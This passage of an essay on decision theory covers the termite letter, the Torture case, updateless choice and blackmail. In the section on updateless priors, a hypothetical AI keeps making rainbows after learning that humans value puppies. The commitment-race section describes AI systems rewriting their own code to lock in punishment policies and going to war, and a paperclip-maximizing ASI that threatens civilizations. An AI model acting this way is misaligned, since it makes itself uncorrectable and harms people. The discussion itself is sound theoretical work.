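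An evidentialist may not regard any of this as a defect. DiGiovanni argues that EDT tells an agent to choose the best *available* act, and that early on, making a commitment is one of those acts. The homeowner should block the letter, or bind herself to refuse it, while she can. If she didn't and now holds the letter, DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as though she were still in the earlier position, since the alternatives she once considered possible don't exist. This view is consistent, but it defends paying if the homeowner didn't block the letter or commit to refusing in time.

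### The Torture case

All these repairs depend on details of the predictor, such as whether the sender tracks decisions or acts and whether the forecast involves a simulation. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore devised a case without a predictor. Captors holding John in a cell have privately tossed a fair coin, and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes either green or red in each of two rounds. The probability of green is 90% if the coin landed heads and 10% if it landed tails.

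Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is certain to be red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. He is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

If he doesn't pay, the light isn't rigged and he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, there are two possible sequences. He may see red in both rounds, in which case the second flash was rigged and gave no evidence, and the first leaves the chance of torture at 90%. Or he may see green and then red, in which case the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. Since he can't tell which sequence he is in, his confidence that he faces torture should be between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore evidence that torture is less likely, so under EDT he pays.

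Paying the dollar doesn't affect the coin. People who pay face torture exactly as often as people who don't, but they see more red lights, so each red light is less alarming. John can't justify paying as protection against a bad decision later, as the homeowner can justify installing her filter, because nothing he does later depends on what he learns. He would refuse to pay under CDT or FDT.

Isaacs and Levinstein also think the tickle defense fails here, because whether John actually pays indicates how he acts in the other round, and no feeling before the choice can replace that evidence. John has to predict his own behavior only in the everyday sense of knowing that he would do the same thing again in the same situation. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

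The case depends on the same dispute about self-locating belief as the simulation repair. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, information about one's own place in the world shouldn't change one's opinion of what the world is like. On that view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he is a payer, the probability that he sees red at least once is 59%, and the probability that he sees red at least once and faces torture is 49.5%. He should therefore be about 84% confident of torture in both cases, so he keeps his dollar.

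Isaacs and Levinstein answer that most philosophers reject the thesis, and that a small change to the story makes it irrelevant anyway. They borrow a device from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, in which a second fair coin determines whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John can then never have the same experience twice, so "I see a dim red light now" gives him no more information about the world than "I see a dim red light at some point."

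| | Chance of a dim red flash if tails | Chance of a dim red flash if heads | Chance of torture, given a dim red flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays | 94.5% | 14.5% | 86.7% |
| He doesn't pay | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Paying adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of a dim red flash whether the coin lands heads or tails. Such flashes are otherwise rare under heads, so the increase is proportionally larger there, and the flash becomes weaker evidence of tails. The difference of 3.3 points is easily worth $1 to someone who fears torture. All the main accounts of self-locating belief give the same figures.

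The same device undermines the simulation repair. Suppose the sender tosses a coin to decide whether the simulated homeowner's letter is on white or blue paper, and uses the other color for the real homeowner. The homeowner is sure that the color won't affect her choice, and her letter is white. If she pays and has no termites, there are two readers, so one always sees white. If she pays and has termites, there is only the simulated reader, who sees white half the time. If she refuses, there are two readers if she has termites and only the simulated one if she doesn't. Even on the cautious rule, the chance of termites is now about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, so she pays. The two readers act alike, but their evidence differs slightly, which violates the first of DiGiovanni's conditions.

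Ratifiability handles the Torture case better. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that it would plausibly stop John from paying, since once he has decided to pay, handing over the dollar gives him no further good news. They still reject ratifiability because it sometimes forbids every act, and they direct their argument at classic EDT.

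## What should an agent that refuses still learn from the letter?

If the homeowner refuses such requests and the sender is never wrong, a letter means that she has termites, and she can have her house treated. Yudkowsky points out that people who refuse get a valuable free warning. Soares and Fallenstein likewise describe the researcher's e-mail as evidence of bad news when the trading agent is one that refuses. Such an agent might still have time to sell its shares. In the Torture case, however, John can do nothing with what the red light indicates.

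The homeowner therefore has to decide separately whether to pay and whether to treat the house. The likelihood of termites doesn't affect whether she should pay, since refusing saves her $1,000 either way, but it should largely determine whether she treats the house.

### What the warning is worth

Suppose a treatment costs $20,000 and cuts the damage from termites from $1,000,000 to $200,000. It saves $800,000 in an infested house and nothing in a sound one, so it is worth buying only if the chance of termites is above 2.5%. With nothing but a 1% rumor to go on, she should leave the house alone:

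Treat: $20,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $22,000

Don't treat: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

If the sender is infallible, a refuser gets a letter only if she has termites. If she treats the house when a letter comes, she loses $220,000 in 1% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $2,200. That is $7,800 less than she would lose on average without the letter.

A payer can get the same information when no letter comes. If she knows about the scheme in advance and the day by which a letter would have come, she can infer from its absence that she has termites. She pays $1,000 in 99% of cases and treats the house in the other 1%.

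| Policy | Sign of termites | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, never treat | A letter, which she ignores | $10,000 |
| Refuse, treat if a letter comes | A letter | $2,200 |
| Pay, never treat | No letter, which she ignores | $10,990 |
| Pay, treat if no letter comes | No letter | $3,190 |

Paying costs her $990 on average whether or not she uses the information. It changes which signal means termites, but she learns no more about the house than if she refused. This also holds if the sender is right 99% of the time. A refuser who treats the house when she gets a letter then loses $2,476 on average, while a payer who treats it when no letter comes loses $3,456. The entire $980 difference is what the payer sends to the sender on average.

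In practice the payer's signal is much easier to miss, because someone who has never received a letter may not know that its absence means anything. A refuser learns about both the scheme and her termites from the letter.

The treatment also limits what the sender can charge. A follower of EDT who holds an infallible sender's letter compares paying with refusing and treating, which would cost $220,000. She still pays the $1,000, but she would never pay more than $220,000. If she knows the scheme in advance, she no longer wants the spam filter, for which she would have paid up to $990 if treatment weren't available. A filter that hid every letter would leave her with no signal and an expected loss of $10,000, compared with $3,190 if she watches the mailbox and pays.

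### Learning from one's own refusal

A follower of CDT has to be careful about the order in which she makes her decisions, because what she believes about the house after reading the letter depends on how likely she had thought she was to pay. She would treat the house at once only if she had put that chance below about 28%. Otherwise the treatment would seem to her a waste of $20,000.

Once she has decided to refuse, she can infer that she has termites, because an infallible sender wrote to someone who refuses, so she should call the exterminator. CDT allows this inference. Under CDT, she can't count the bad news as a reason against refusing, but after she has refused, she may learn from her choice as she would from anything else. If she had thought herself equally likely to pay or refuse, and had decided about the payment and the treatment at the same time, she would refuse, skip the treatment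 and a moment later regret skipping it.

Agents that follow FDT also call the exterminator. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that agents following causal decision theory and agents following FDT have similar beliefs about the actual world when they get the letter, even if they imagine different consequences of paying.

### Warnings, inspections and repairs

An agent should act on or pay for some messages. If a neighbor writes to a homeowner whenever her house has termites and asks for nothing, a homeowner who gets the note should treat the house. Her expected loss is $2,200, the same as the refuser's in the termite case.

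Suppose instead that, before any letter arrives, an inspector offers to find out whether she has termites. The answer would reduce her expected loss from $10,000 to $2,200, so she should pay up to $7,800 for it, as every theory discussed so far implies. If the inspector charges $1,000, her total expected loss is $3,200. The payer who watches her mailbox in effect buys the same information, which refusers get free. Her total expected loss is $3,190, or $10 less than with the inspector, because she doesn't pay in the 1% of cases in which she has termites.

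A firm might also offer to remove any termites for $1,000. For an owner who thinks termites are 1% likely because of a rumor, this service is worth up to $10,000. The firm's customers have sound houses, as do people who pay after receiving the letter, but only the customers' houses are sound because of the payment.

A warning normally can't hurt, because free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, as London and Mohseni recount in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) restates the usual reason, which is that an agent who can ignore what she learns is never worse off for learning it. The paper also proves that free information can have negative value for a cautious agent who works with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, if she is compelled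 to act on it.

A follower of EDT is free to ignore the letter, but that would mean refusing to pay. Once she has read it, she values refusing at $999,000 less than paying if no treatment is available. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her because, as London and Mohseni explain, it assumes act-state independence, meaning that the probabilities of the possible states don't vary with the agent's act. Under EDT they do vary once she has the letter. A follower of CDT uses the same probability of termites for both acts, so the letter can't harm her.

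### A sender who might be lying

So far the homeowner has been sure that the sender follows the stated rule. Suppose she is only fairly sure, and gives probability h to the sender being honest and infallible. Otherwise the sender is a fraud who knows nothing about her house and writes to everyone. With a 1% rumor, a refuser who gets a letter should reason as follows:

Pr(termites | letter, refuse) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99h)

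If she was 90% confident before the letter came that its sender was honest, the letter raises her chance of termites to about 9%, which is enough to justify the treatment. The increase is limited because the letter is also evidence of fraud. An honest sender writes to only 1% of refusers, while a fraud writes to all of them, so her confidence that the sender is honest falls to about 8%. She should treat the house only if that confidence was at least 61% before the letter came. A cheap inspection would be a sensible first step in any case.

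The result depends heavily on how many houses frauds write to. If they pick one house in a hundred at random, getting a letter is no longer evidence against the sender's honesty, and a prior confidence of 1.5% is enough to justify the treatment.

This affects whether she should pay only if she follows EDT. If frauds write to everyone, a follower of EDT would send $1,000 to a sender she had thought was only about 5% likely to be honest, for the same reason that she would pay a forecaster barely better than a coin toss.

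### How an updateless policy uses evidence

An updateless agent can also use the warning, because her policy can include "if a letter comes, refuse and treat the house." That policy has an expected loss of $2,200 under the probabilities she held before any letter came. This is the lowest loss in the table above, so she adopts the policy.

The sender forecasts only whether she would pay, so her plans for the treatment don't affect whether a letter comes. The best treatment plan is therefore the one she would choose after updating on the letter. Choosing a policy in advance can give a different answer from updating only on whether to pay, and even there she refuses, as a follower of CDT does.

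The updateless homeowner and a follower of CDT act differently if the sender's rule changes. Suppose the sender resents giving free advice, and no longer writes to refusers with termites if they would treat the house on getting a letter. Someone with the policy of refusing and treating now gets no letters, and her expected loss returns to $10,000. Payers still get letters when their houses are sound, so a payer who knows the scheme can treat the house when no letter comes, and her expected loss is only $3,190. The updateless homeowner therefore becomes a payer. In 99% of cases she gets a letter, knows that her house is sound, and sends $1,000 anyway, because only people who would do so can infer from the lack of a letter that they have termites. A follower of CDT would keep the money each time and so would get no warning.

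Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless choice with Demski, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent who lets her actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to her circumstances but may also give others a way to exploit her. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything, because for her, learning is just reacting to new information as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and conceded that describing these agents as scared of information had been a caricature. In Soto's view, the trade-off is over which information an action should depend on, and no rule settles that for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities she starts from.

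### Which earlier beliefs?

It isn't obvious which prior the homeowner should use. She could go back to what she believed an hour before the mail came, the day before she heard the rumor, or in her childhood. Few adults would want to be bound by the plans they would have made as children, when they believed many false things.

The usual version of the story makes matters worse because the letter itself explains the scheme. The agent may therefore never have known the sender's rule without also knowing that a letter had come. If so, she has never held the beliefs she is supposed to choose from, which include the rule but not the letter. She has to construct them, and someone has to specify what she keeps and what she forgets.

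*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that the value causal decision theory (CDT) gives to a policy can also depend on the exact moment from which the agent evaluates it. In a version of Newcomb's problem where genes determine whether the agent takes one box or two, the agent could even evaluate the policy from a time before its birth and imagine altering those genes.

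With the original termite letter, these choices make little difference. As long as the homeowner's disposition to pay is unrelated to whether she has termites, refusing is better from every standpoint at which she isn't certain she has them. She can also take the rumor into account. It would have reached her whatever her policy was, so an updateless agent responds to it just as an updating one would.

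One participant in the discussion of Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on the results of her own calculations but not on her observations. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The letter is an observation, so she would still refuse. Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted whether the two kinds of information can be sharply separated, and that an agent who follows the rule could still lose out to others who don't. The participant accepted that the rule would sometimes give up some value, but preferred that to the confusion of not updating on logic.

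### If those beliefs were poor

A more serious problem arises when the prior gives some probability to an absurd hypothesis. Suppose the homeowner initially thought there was a 0.2% chance that an eccentric billionaire secretly gives $1,000,000 to everyone who would pay a termite letter. By that prior, being a payer brings her an expected $2,000 from the billionaire and costs her an expected $988 or so if he doesn't exist. If she never updates, she keeps paying however much evidence she collects that there is no billionaire. A follower of CDT who has seen the same evidence refuses.

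Demski makes this point with stranger examples in *In defense of open-minded UDT* (updateless decision theory). One is a world of lizards who reward agents for updating everywhere else. In another, a predictor tosses a coin once and then returns every week. If the coin landed tails, the predictor asks for $100 each time. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent who has seen tails pays $100 a week forever. Demski expects many readers who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

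A commenter asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem by giving such beings very low probabilities. That would deal with the billionaire, since the agent stops paying if her prior gives his world less than about a 0.1% chance, but not with the coin, which really was fair. The agent would also need a good prior before she had learned much. In the thread *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a critic of updateless choice argues that any prior falls far short of covering everything one would need to know to commit to a policy forever. A defender answers that getting stuck in one's first opinions is a fault in how people weigh evidence, and that choosing policies well cures it. That answer works only if the prior already favors a policy of learning, and in the billionaire example it doesn't.

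Demski has considered letting the agent update after a long delay. The agent would choose using beliefs that lag behind her evidence but eventually reflect all of it, so at some point she would stop paying over the old coin toss. The drawback is that she would then have a reason to rewrite herself to never update.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a narrower exception in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A limited agent may fail to think of a possibility at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely. When she becomes aware of one, they propose that she revise her prior to include it and use the revised prior to reconsider her commitments. In the comments, defenders of the proposal explain that she should use the prior she ought to have had if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and not defer to her less aware self.

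This exception suits the homeowner. Before the letter, she had probably never imagined a sender who could forecast her choices, so she had no policy for one. On reading it, she learns that such schemes are possible, adds such senders to her prior, asks what policy she would then have chosen, and refuses. She still doesn't count the fact that a letter came to her. The exception helps less with the billionaire, because she had thought of him all along.

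The debate is still open. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum summary that Demski last edited in May 2026, says that updateless theory works well in well-defined problems with a high prior probability, but that "in some senses" it "does not learn." The newest proposal it lists is Demski's *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025, which treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain.

Demski gives the example of an AI that must find out what humans value. It thinks they are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will soon have enough evidence to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whichever one humans turn out to value has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless AI learns what humans value and acts on it.

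But suppose that, under each hypothesis, humans care just as much about what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after it learns that humans love puppies.

Demski's remedy uses what an updating agent would do as the fallback. The AI may depart from the fallback only if the result is no worse under any hypothesis, and among the permitted policies it picks the one that maximizes the product of the gains under each hypothesis. Always making rainbows would achieve nothing under the puppy hypothesis, so the AI can't choose it. A commenter objected that if humans care equally about both cases, rainbows are the better choice because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this is right if the even odds describe what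 humans want, but not if they describe uncertainty about which one humans truly want. Demski also concedes that two exactly opposed hypotheses can block every improvement, since any change that is better under one is worse under the other.

Whether the homeowner pays depends on the fallback. If the fallback is what a follower of CDT would do, she refuses. Adding the billionaire's world doesn't change this, because paying would leave her worse off in the ordinary world. But Demski suggests EDT with updating as one possible fallback, and under that she pays. If the ordinary world is the only hypothesis, she can improve on that fallback by refusing. If the billionaire's world is also a hypothesis, she has to keep paying, because refusing would cost her $1,000,000 there.

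## Should an agent also refuse real threats?

Paying in response to a termite letter has no effect on the house, but paying someone who makes a real threat prevents the harm they would otherwise cause. An agent who refuses the letter because paying would achieve nothing therefore can't refuse a real threat for the same reason.

### Threats that depend on a forecast

Soares and Fallenstein used Evidential Blackmail against EDT and devised a companion case, Counterfactual Blackmail, against CDT. It has the same trading agent and the same sums of money. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher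 is very averse to risk and will release the virus and demand the money only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt this into Mechanical Blackmail, which uses the termite letter's amounts. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both the blackmailer and the target, and has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer perfectly predicts whether she would pay. If she would, the blackmailer starts the program, which also sends her a letter with the demand. Otherwise the blackmailer does nothing.

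These threateners have to be choosy because a refusal would hurt them too. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so the scheme is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9% likely to pay. A researcher who cared only about average winnings could release the virus when just over 60% sure. The termite sender doesn't have to be choosy, because a refusal costs only the postage.

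### Why CDT pays

When the blackmail letter arrives, the program is already running. The target compares two losses:

Pay: $1,000

Refuse: $1,000,000

A homeowner who follows EDT sees the same two figures when she holds a termite letter from an infallible sender. For her, the million reflects what refusing would indicate about her house, whereas in a real threat it is damage that refusing would allow to happen. The causal graph of a real threat has an arrow from the target's act to the publication, so intervening on the act also changes the damage, and a target who follows CDT pays.

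She also pays under EDT. Her act is still evidence about whether the blackmailer predicted her correctly, but that no longer affects what she stands to lose, because the program will publish unless she pays. By the same reasoning, the trading agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, whichever theory it follows.

Everyone who receives the blackmail letter does $999,000 better by paying. With the termite letter, payers came out ahead among recipients only because so few of them had termites. But if we compare all potential targets of a perfect predictor, including those who never hear from the blackmailer, refusers lose nothing and payers lose $1,000 each. Refusing the termite letter was better whether we compared acts or policies. With a real threat, paying is the better act but refusing is the better policy, and the same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem.

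A follower of CDT can see this in advance. Before the blackmailer makes the prediction, she would spend up to $1,000 on a device that bound her to refuse, whereas she needed no such device for the termite letter. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about the trading agent. CDT recommends building an agent that refuses, but recommends paying once the virus is out.

Updateless choice removes this conflict. The trading agent compares the policies of paying, which loses $100 million, and refusing, which loses nothing because the researcher never releases the virus. It therefore refuses even if it sees a virus. Soares and Fallenstein compare an updateless agent to one that can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. But an updateless version of CDT still pays in their Retro Blackmail problem, where the researcher predicts from a copy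 of the agent's original code.

If the predictor is accurate enough, the procedures respond as follows:

| Procedure | Termite letter | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

Under FDT, a target who holds the letter considers what her algorithm returns when it receives such a letter. The blackmailer foresees the answer and starts the program only if it is "pay", in which case she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer leaves her alone, so she refuses.

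This reasoning depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Let D be the damage, d the demand, and e the probability that the blackmailer threatens someone who would in fact refuse. Assume that everyone who would pay receives a threat. Under FDT, the expected losses are:

Pay: d

Refuse: e × D

She refuses if e is below d / D. In Mechanical Blackmail, that is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of this line. In the first, the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, so refusing costs $900 on average and the target refuses. She refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose the full $1,000,000. In the second, she pays at an error rate printed as 0.011%, which appears to be a misprint for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at the printed rate, so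 she would refuse, whereas at 0.11% it would cost $1,100 and she would pay.

If the blackmailer also overlooks some people who would pay, the agent should refuse when the chance that a refuser gets a threat, divided by the chance that a payer gets one, is below d / D. When both kinds of mistake are equally common, this lowers the threshold in Mechanical Blackmail only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

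In Counterfactual Blackmail the demand is two thirds of the damage, so the trading agent would refuse a researcher who wrongly threatened as many as 66% of refusers. Small demands are much harder to refuse. If a blackmailer is known to threaten 1% of refusers by mistake, a follower of FDT would pay up to $10,000 to avoid $1,000,000 of damage, and up to $100 if the figure is 0.01%. A reputation for carelessness is therefore worth money to a blackmailer, although each target who refuses costs the blackmailer $1,000,000.

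None of this applies to the termite letter, because no mistake by the sender can put termites in the house.

### What a threat reveals about its target

The termite letter is evidence about both the house and the homeowner, whereas a threat is mainly evidence about its recipient, because a competent extortionist threatens the people it expects to pay.

Suppose a target isn't sure how she would react to blackmail. Before the letter came, she thought there was a probability c that she would pay. The blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and 0.09% of those who would refuse. By Bayes' rule:

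Pr(she would pay | threat) = c / [c + (1 − c) × 0.0009]

| Chance she gave to paying before the threat | Chance given the threat |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.7% |

Someone who was 99% sure she would stand firm should now be about 92% confident that she will give in. An onlooker who knew nothing else about her should bet accordingly.

But this forecast gives her no reason to pay. The blackmailer was trying to predict her decision, so if she pays because the blackmailer expects it, she makes the forecast true by deferring to it. A reader commenting on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* considers an infallible blackmailer and concludes that anyone who receives a threat can be certain she won't follow FDT, but adds that this certainty doesn't prevent her from following it.

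Nate Soares makes a similar point with a joke. Someone offers you a cookie or a bonk on the head, and tells you that you are going to choose the bonk. You would still prefer the cookie, and your choice can make the statement false, as with the supposed fact about the cosmic ray. Followers of CDT and EDT likewise pay blackmailers to avoid the damage, not because someone has predicted that they will pay.

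If the target already knows that she always refuses, the threat is instead evidence about the blackmailer, who either made a mistake or threatens people whatever they would do. Suppose that 0.05% of blackmailers threaten everyone and that the rest wrongly threaten 0.04% of refusers. A refuser who faces a blackmailer then has about a 0.09% chance of being threatened. If she is threatened, there is a 56% chance that the blackmailer threatens everyone.

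She can't tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart. If she paid because this threat would probably have come anyway, she would have to reason the same way about every threat, and the accurate blackmailers would foresee that and begin to threaten her. Under FDT, she has already counted both kinds in the 0.09%, and she refuses. She can still use what she has learned to prepare her family for the publication, just as a homeowner who refuses to pay can still call the exterminator.

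### Threateners who threaten everyone

If a blackmailer threatens people whatever their policies, e is 100%, and by the formula the target should refuse only if the demand is larger than the damage. Under FDT she pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, because refusing would not have prevented the threat. If the other blackmailers never make mistakes and she can't tell the two kinds apart, she pays them all when more than one blackmailer in 1,000 threatens everyone.

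A threatener therefore has a motive to become someone who threatens people regardless. *The Blackmail Equation*, a blog post relaying a model of Yudkowsky's, illustrates this with a baron and a countess who have had an affair. Each would lose 100 units of utility if the affair were revealed, and a payment would move 10 units from her to him. The baron can choose how to respond to her decision, and he compares his four possible tactics by working out her best reply to each.

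| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses blackmail. The harm he would suffer from carrying out his threat makes no difference, because the countess pays and he never has to carry it out. He could even add a promise to burn down his own palace. But the blackmail works only if she believes he is committed and treats his tactic as fixed, while he treats hers as a response to his. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. The baron and the countess can't both have it over each other. Her brother, an archduke, could have it over the baron by committing to shoot him if he blackmails her.

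A commenter asked why the countess could not already have committed never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that "who precommits first wins", so her commitment comes too late to help if the baron is already bound to reveal the affair when she makes up her mind. A third objected that "first" has no clear meaning for agents whose source code has always determined what they will do.

With the sums from Mechanical Blackmail, the possible combinations of policies are:

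| | Target pays only those who threaten everyone | Target never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only likely payers | No threat | No threat |
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | Blackmailer gains $1,000, target loses $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |

A blackmailer who sees that the target never pays does best to be selective about whom to threaten, but if the target sees that the blackmailer threatens everyone, she does best to pay. Each would therefore like to make a commitment that the other learns of before choosing. If neither checks the other's commitment, they may both lose $1,000,000.

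Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this kind of competition a commitment race. Kokotajlo describes agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences, and ignore how a situation came about, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Kokotajlo compares the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

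Whether an agent counts as committing first depends more on what the agents have learned about each other than on the clock. An agent that studies the other side before committing may discover a commitment that it then has to submit to. This gives each agent a reason to commit early, when it knows little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish bullies and alter their own code to make the decision permanent. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing gains fairly. Years later they meet, each finds the other's demands abusive, and they go to war.

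Kokotajlo also describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. So an agent that adopts an updateless policy of refusing threats is still in the race, and may be committing itself before it understands whom it will face. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't bind him.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more optimistic. It argues that an AI system that wants only to make paperclips would carry out threats only against civilizations that had not committed to retaliating, because attacking the others would leave it with fewer paperclips. A commitment to retaliate therefore protects a civilization from threateners that check for one before they act. The essay acknowledges that this solution is incomplete, because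 whoever commits before seeing the other side's commitment seems to benefit too much.

The commenter who asked about the countess also suggested a more selective policy. The countess would give in only to people who would have threatened her even if she had committed herself never to pay, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. Nobody could then profit by turning himself into such a person. But to follow this policy, she has to know how the baron became so stubborn. If she mistakes a calculated commitment for natural stubbornness, she pays him, and if she makes the opposite mistake, she refuses and he reveals the affair.

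### The objection from a certain loss

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, thinks that refusing can be insane. Suppose you can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, though not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose otherwise.

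If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the formula above a follower of FDT should refuse to pay $1 as long as the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A commenter complained that Schwarz had misdescribed the theory, because FDT pays if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz agreed that it sometimes pays, but asked whether it would refuse to pay even $1 if the blackmailer were reliable enough. It would, because refusing is the better policy for any demand, however small, if the error rate is low enough.

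MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the complaint into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. MacAskill argues that any plausible decision theory should respect this principle and that FDT violates it.

In MacAskill's example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there after predicting that she would take Right, and would have put nothing there if it had predicted Left. The predictor left a note explaining all this, and makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from what she does.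 FDT recommends Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right.

Bomb has the same structure as Mechanical Blackmail, although nobody demands money. The agent can pay a small sum to avoid a great harm, and the harm is there only because a predictor expected her to pay. The same formula applies, with e equal to one in a trillion trillion and d equal to $100, so she takes Left unless she considers her death worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

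Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. But he offers changing what the agent wants as another way to get the benefits of refusing. A proud person may prefer ruin to submission, and if blackmailers know this, they will leave him alone even though he follows CDT. Defenders of FDT answer that this replaces the problem with a different one. Schwarz accepts this, since he aims to describe an agent who would do well in a world like ours.

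The pride would have to be extreme, because in Mechanical Blackmail a follower of CDT refuses only if the humiliation of paying is as bad as losing another $999,000. Someone that proud would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone, even though refusing costs him $1,000,000 and deters no one. A follower of FDT would pay that blackmailer.

### What would have happened if she had refused?

Some replies appeal to how rarely the loss occurs. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, and that they save $100 in every other case. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who likens MacAskill's argument to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it. But the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, whereas the agent in Bomb has read the note. The comparison supports adopting the policy before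 the prediction, which MacAskill can accept, but it doesn't explain why the agent should still follow the policy when she can see the bomb.

A published response to Schwarz dismisses his comparison as irrelevant because followers of FDT never receive the threat. Schwarz replied that he had assumed a fallible blackmailer, who would threaten some of them anyway. The respondent then gave an example in which someone who pays loses 1 unit, someone who refuses loses 9, and the blackmailer is equally accurate at predicting both kinds of people. In this example, followers of FDT refuse if that accuracy is above 90%. This shows which policy does better on average. Schwarz had already granted that followers of FDT often do better by that measure, but he doubts that it is the right one for someone who is already facing a threat.

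Soares answers more directly that followers of FDT don't pass up guaranteed payoffs at all. He argues this from Parfit's hitchhiker, a case about paying for a rescue, but the reasoning also applies to threats. To apply MacAskill's principle, we need to know what each act would yield. According to CDT, if the target refused, the program would still be running and she would lose $1,000,000. According to FDT, if her algorithm returned "refuse", an accurate blackmailer would never have started the program, so refusing would cost her nothing and give her the higher payoff. Both sides can accept the principle and still disagree about what refusing would lead to.

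Soares concedes that a critic may fairly call it crazy to imagine one's observations changing along with one's choice. Schwarz makes roughly this objection. To evaluate refusing the blackmailer, a follower of FDT considers a situation in which no demand arrives, so she has nothing to refuse. But Schwarz points out that in ordinary English it is trivially true that if she were to refuse, she would refuse. He recommends that FDT's defenders describe their theory in terms of what would be the case if FDT recommended the act, rather than what would happen if she performed it. But that brings back the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

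Soares also answers the objection that real predictors make mistakes. He divides the problem into a case where the blackmailer's forecast tracks what the target would do and a case where it doesn't. EDT, CDT and FDT all weight each case by its probability, and all three would pay if the forecast didn't track her behavior, so they can disagree only in the case where it does. Soares argues that refusing in that case contradicts the problem's setup, because the target has received a message that the blackmailer would not have sent to a refuser.

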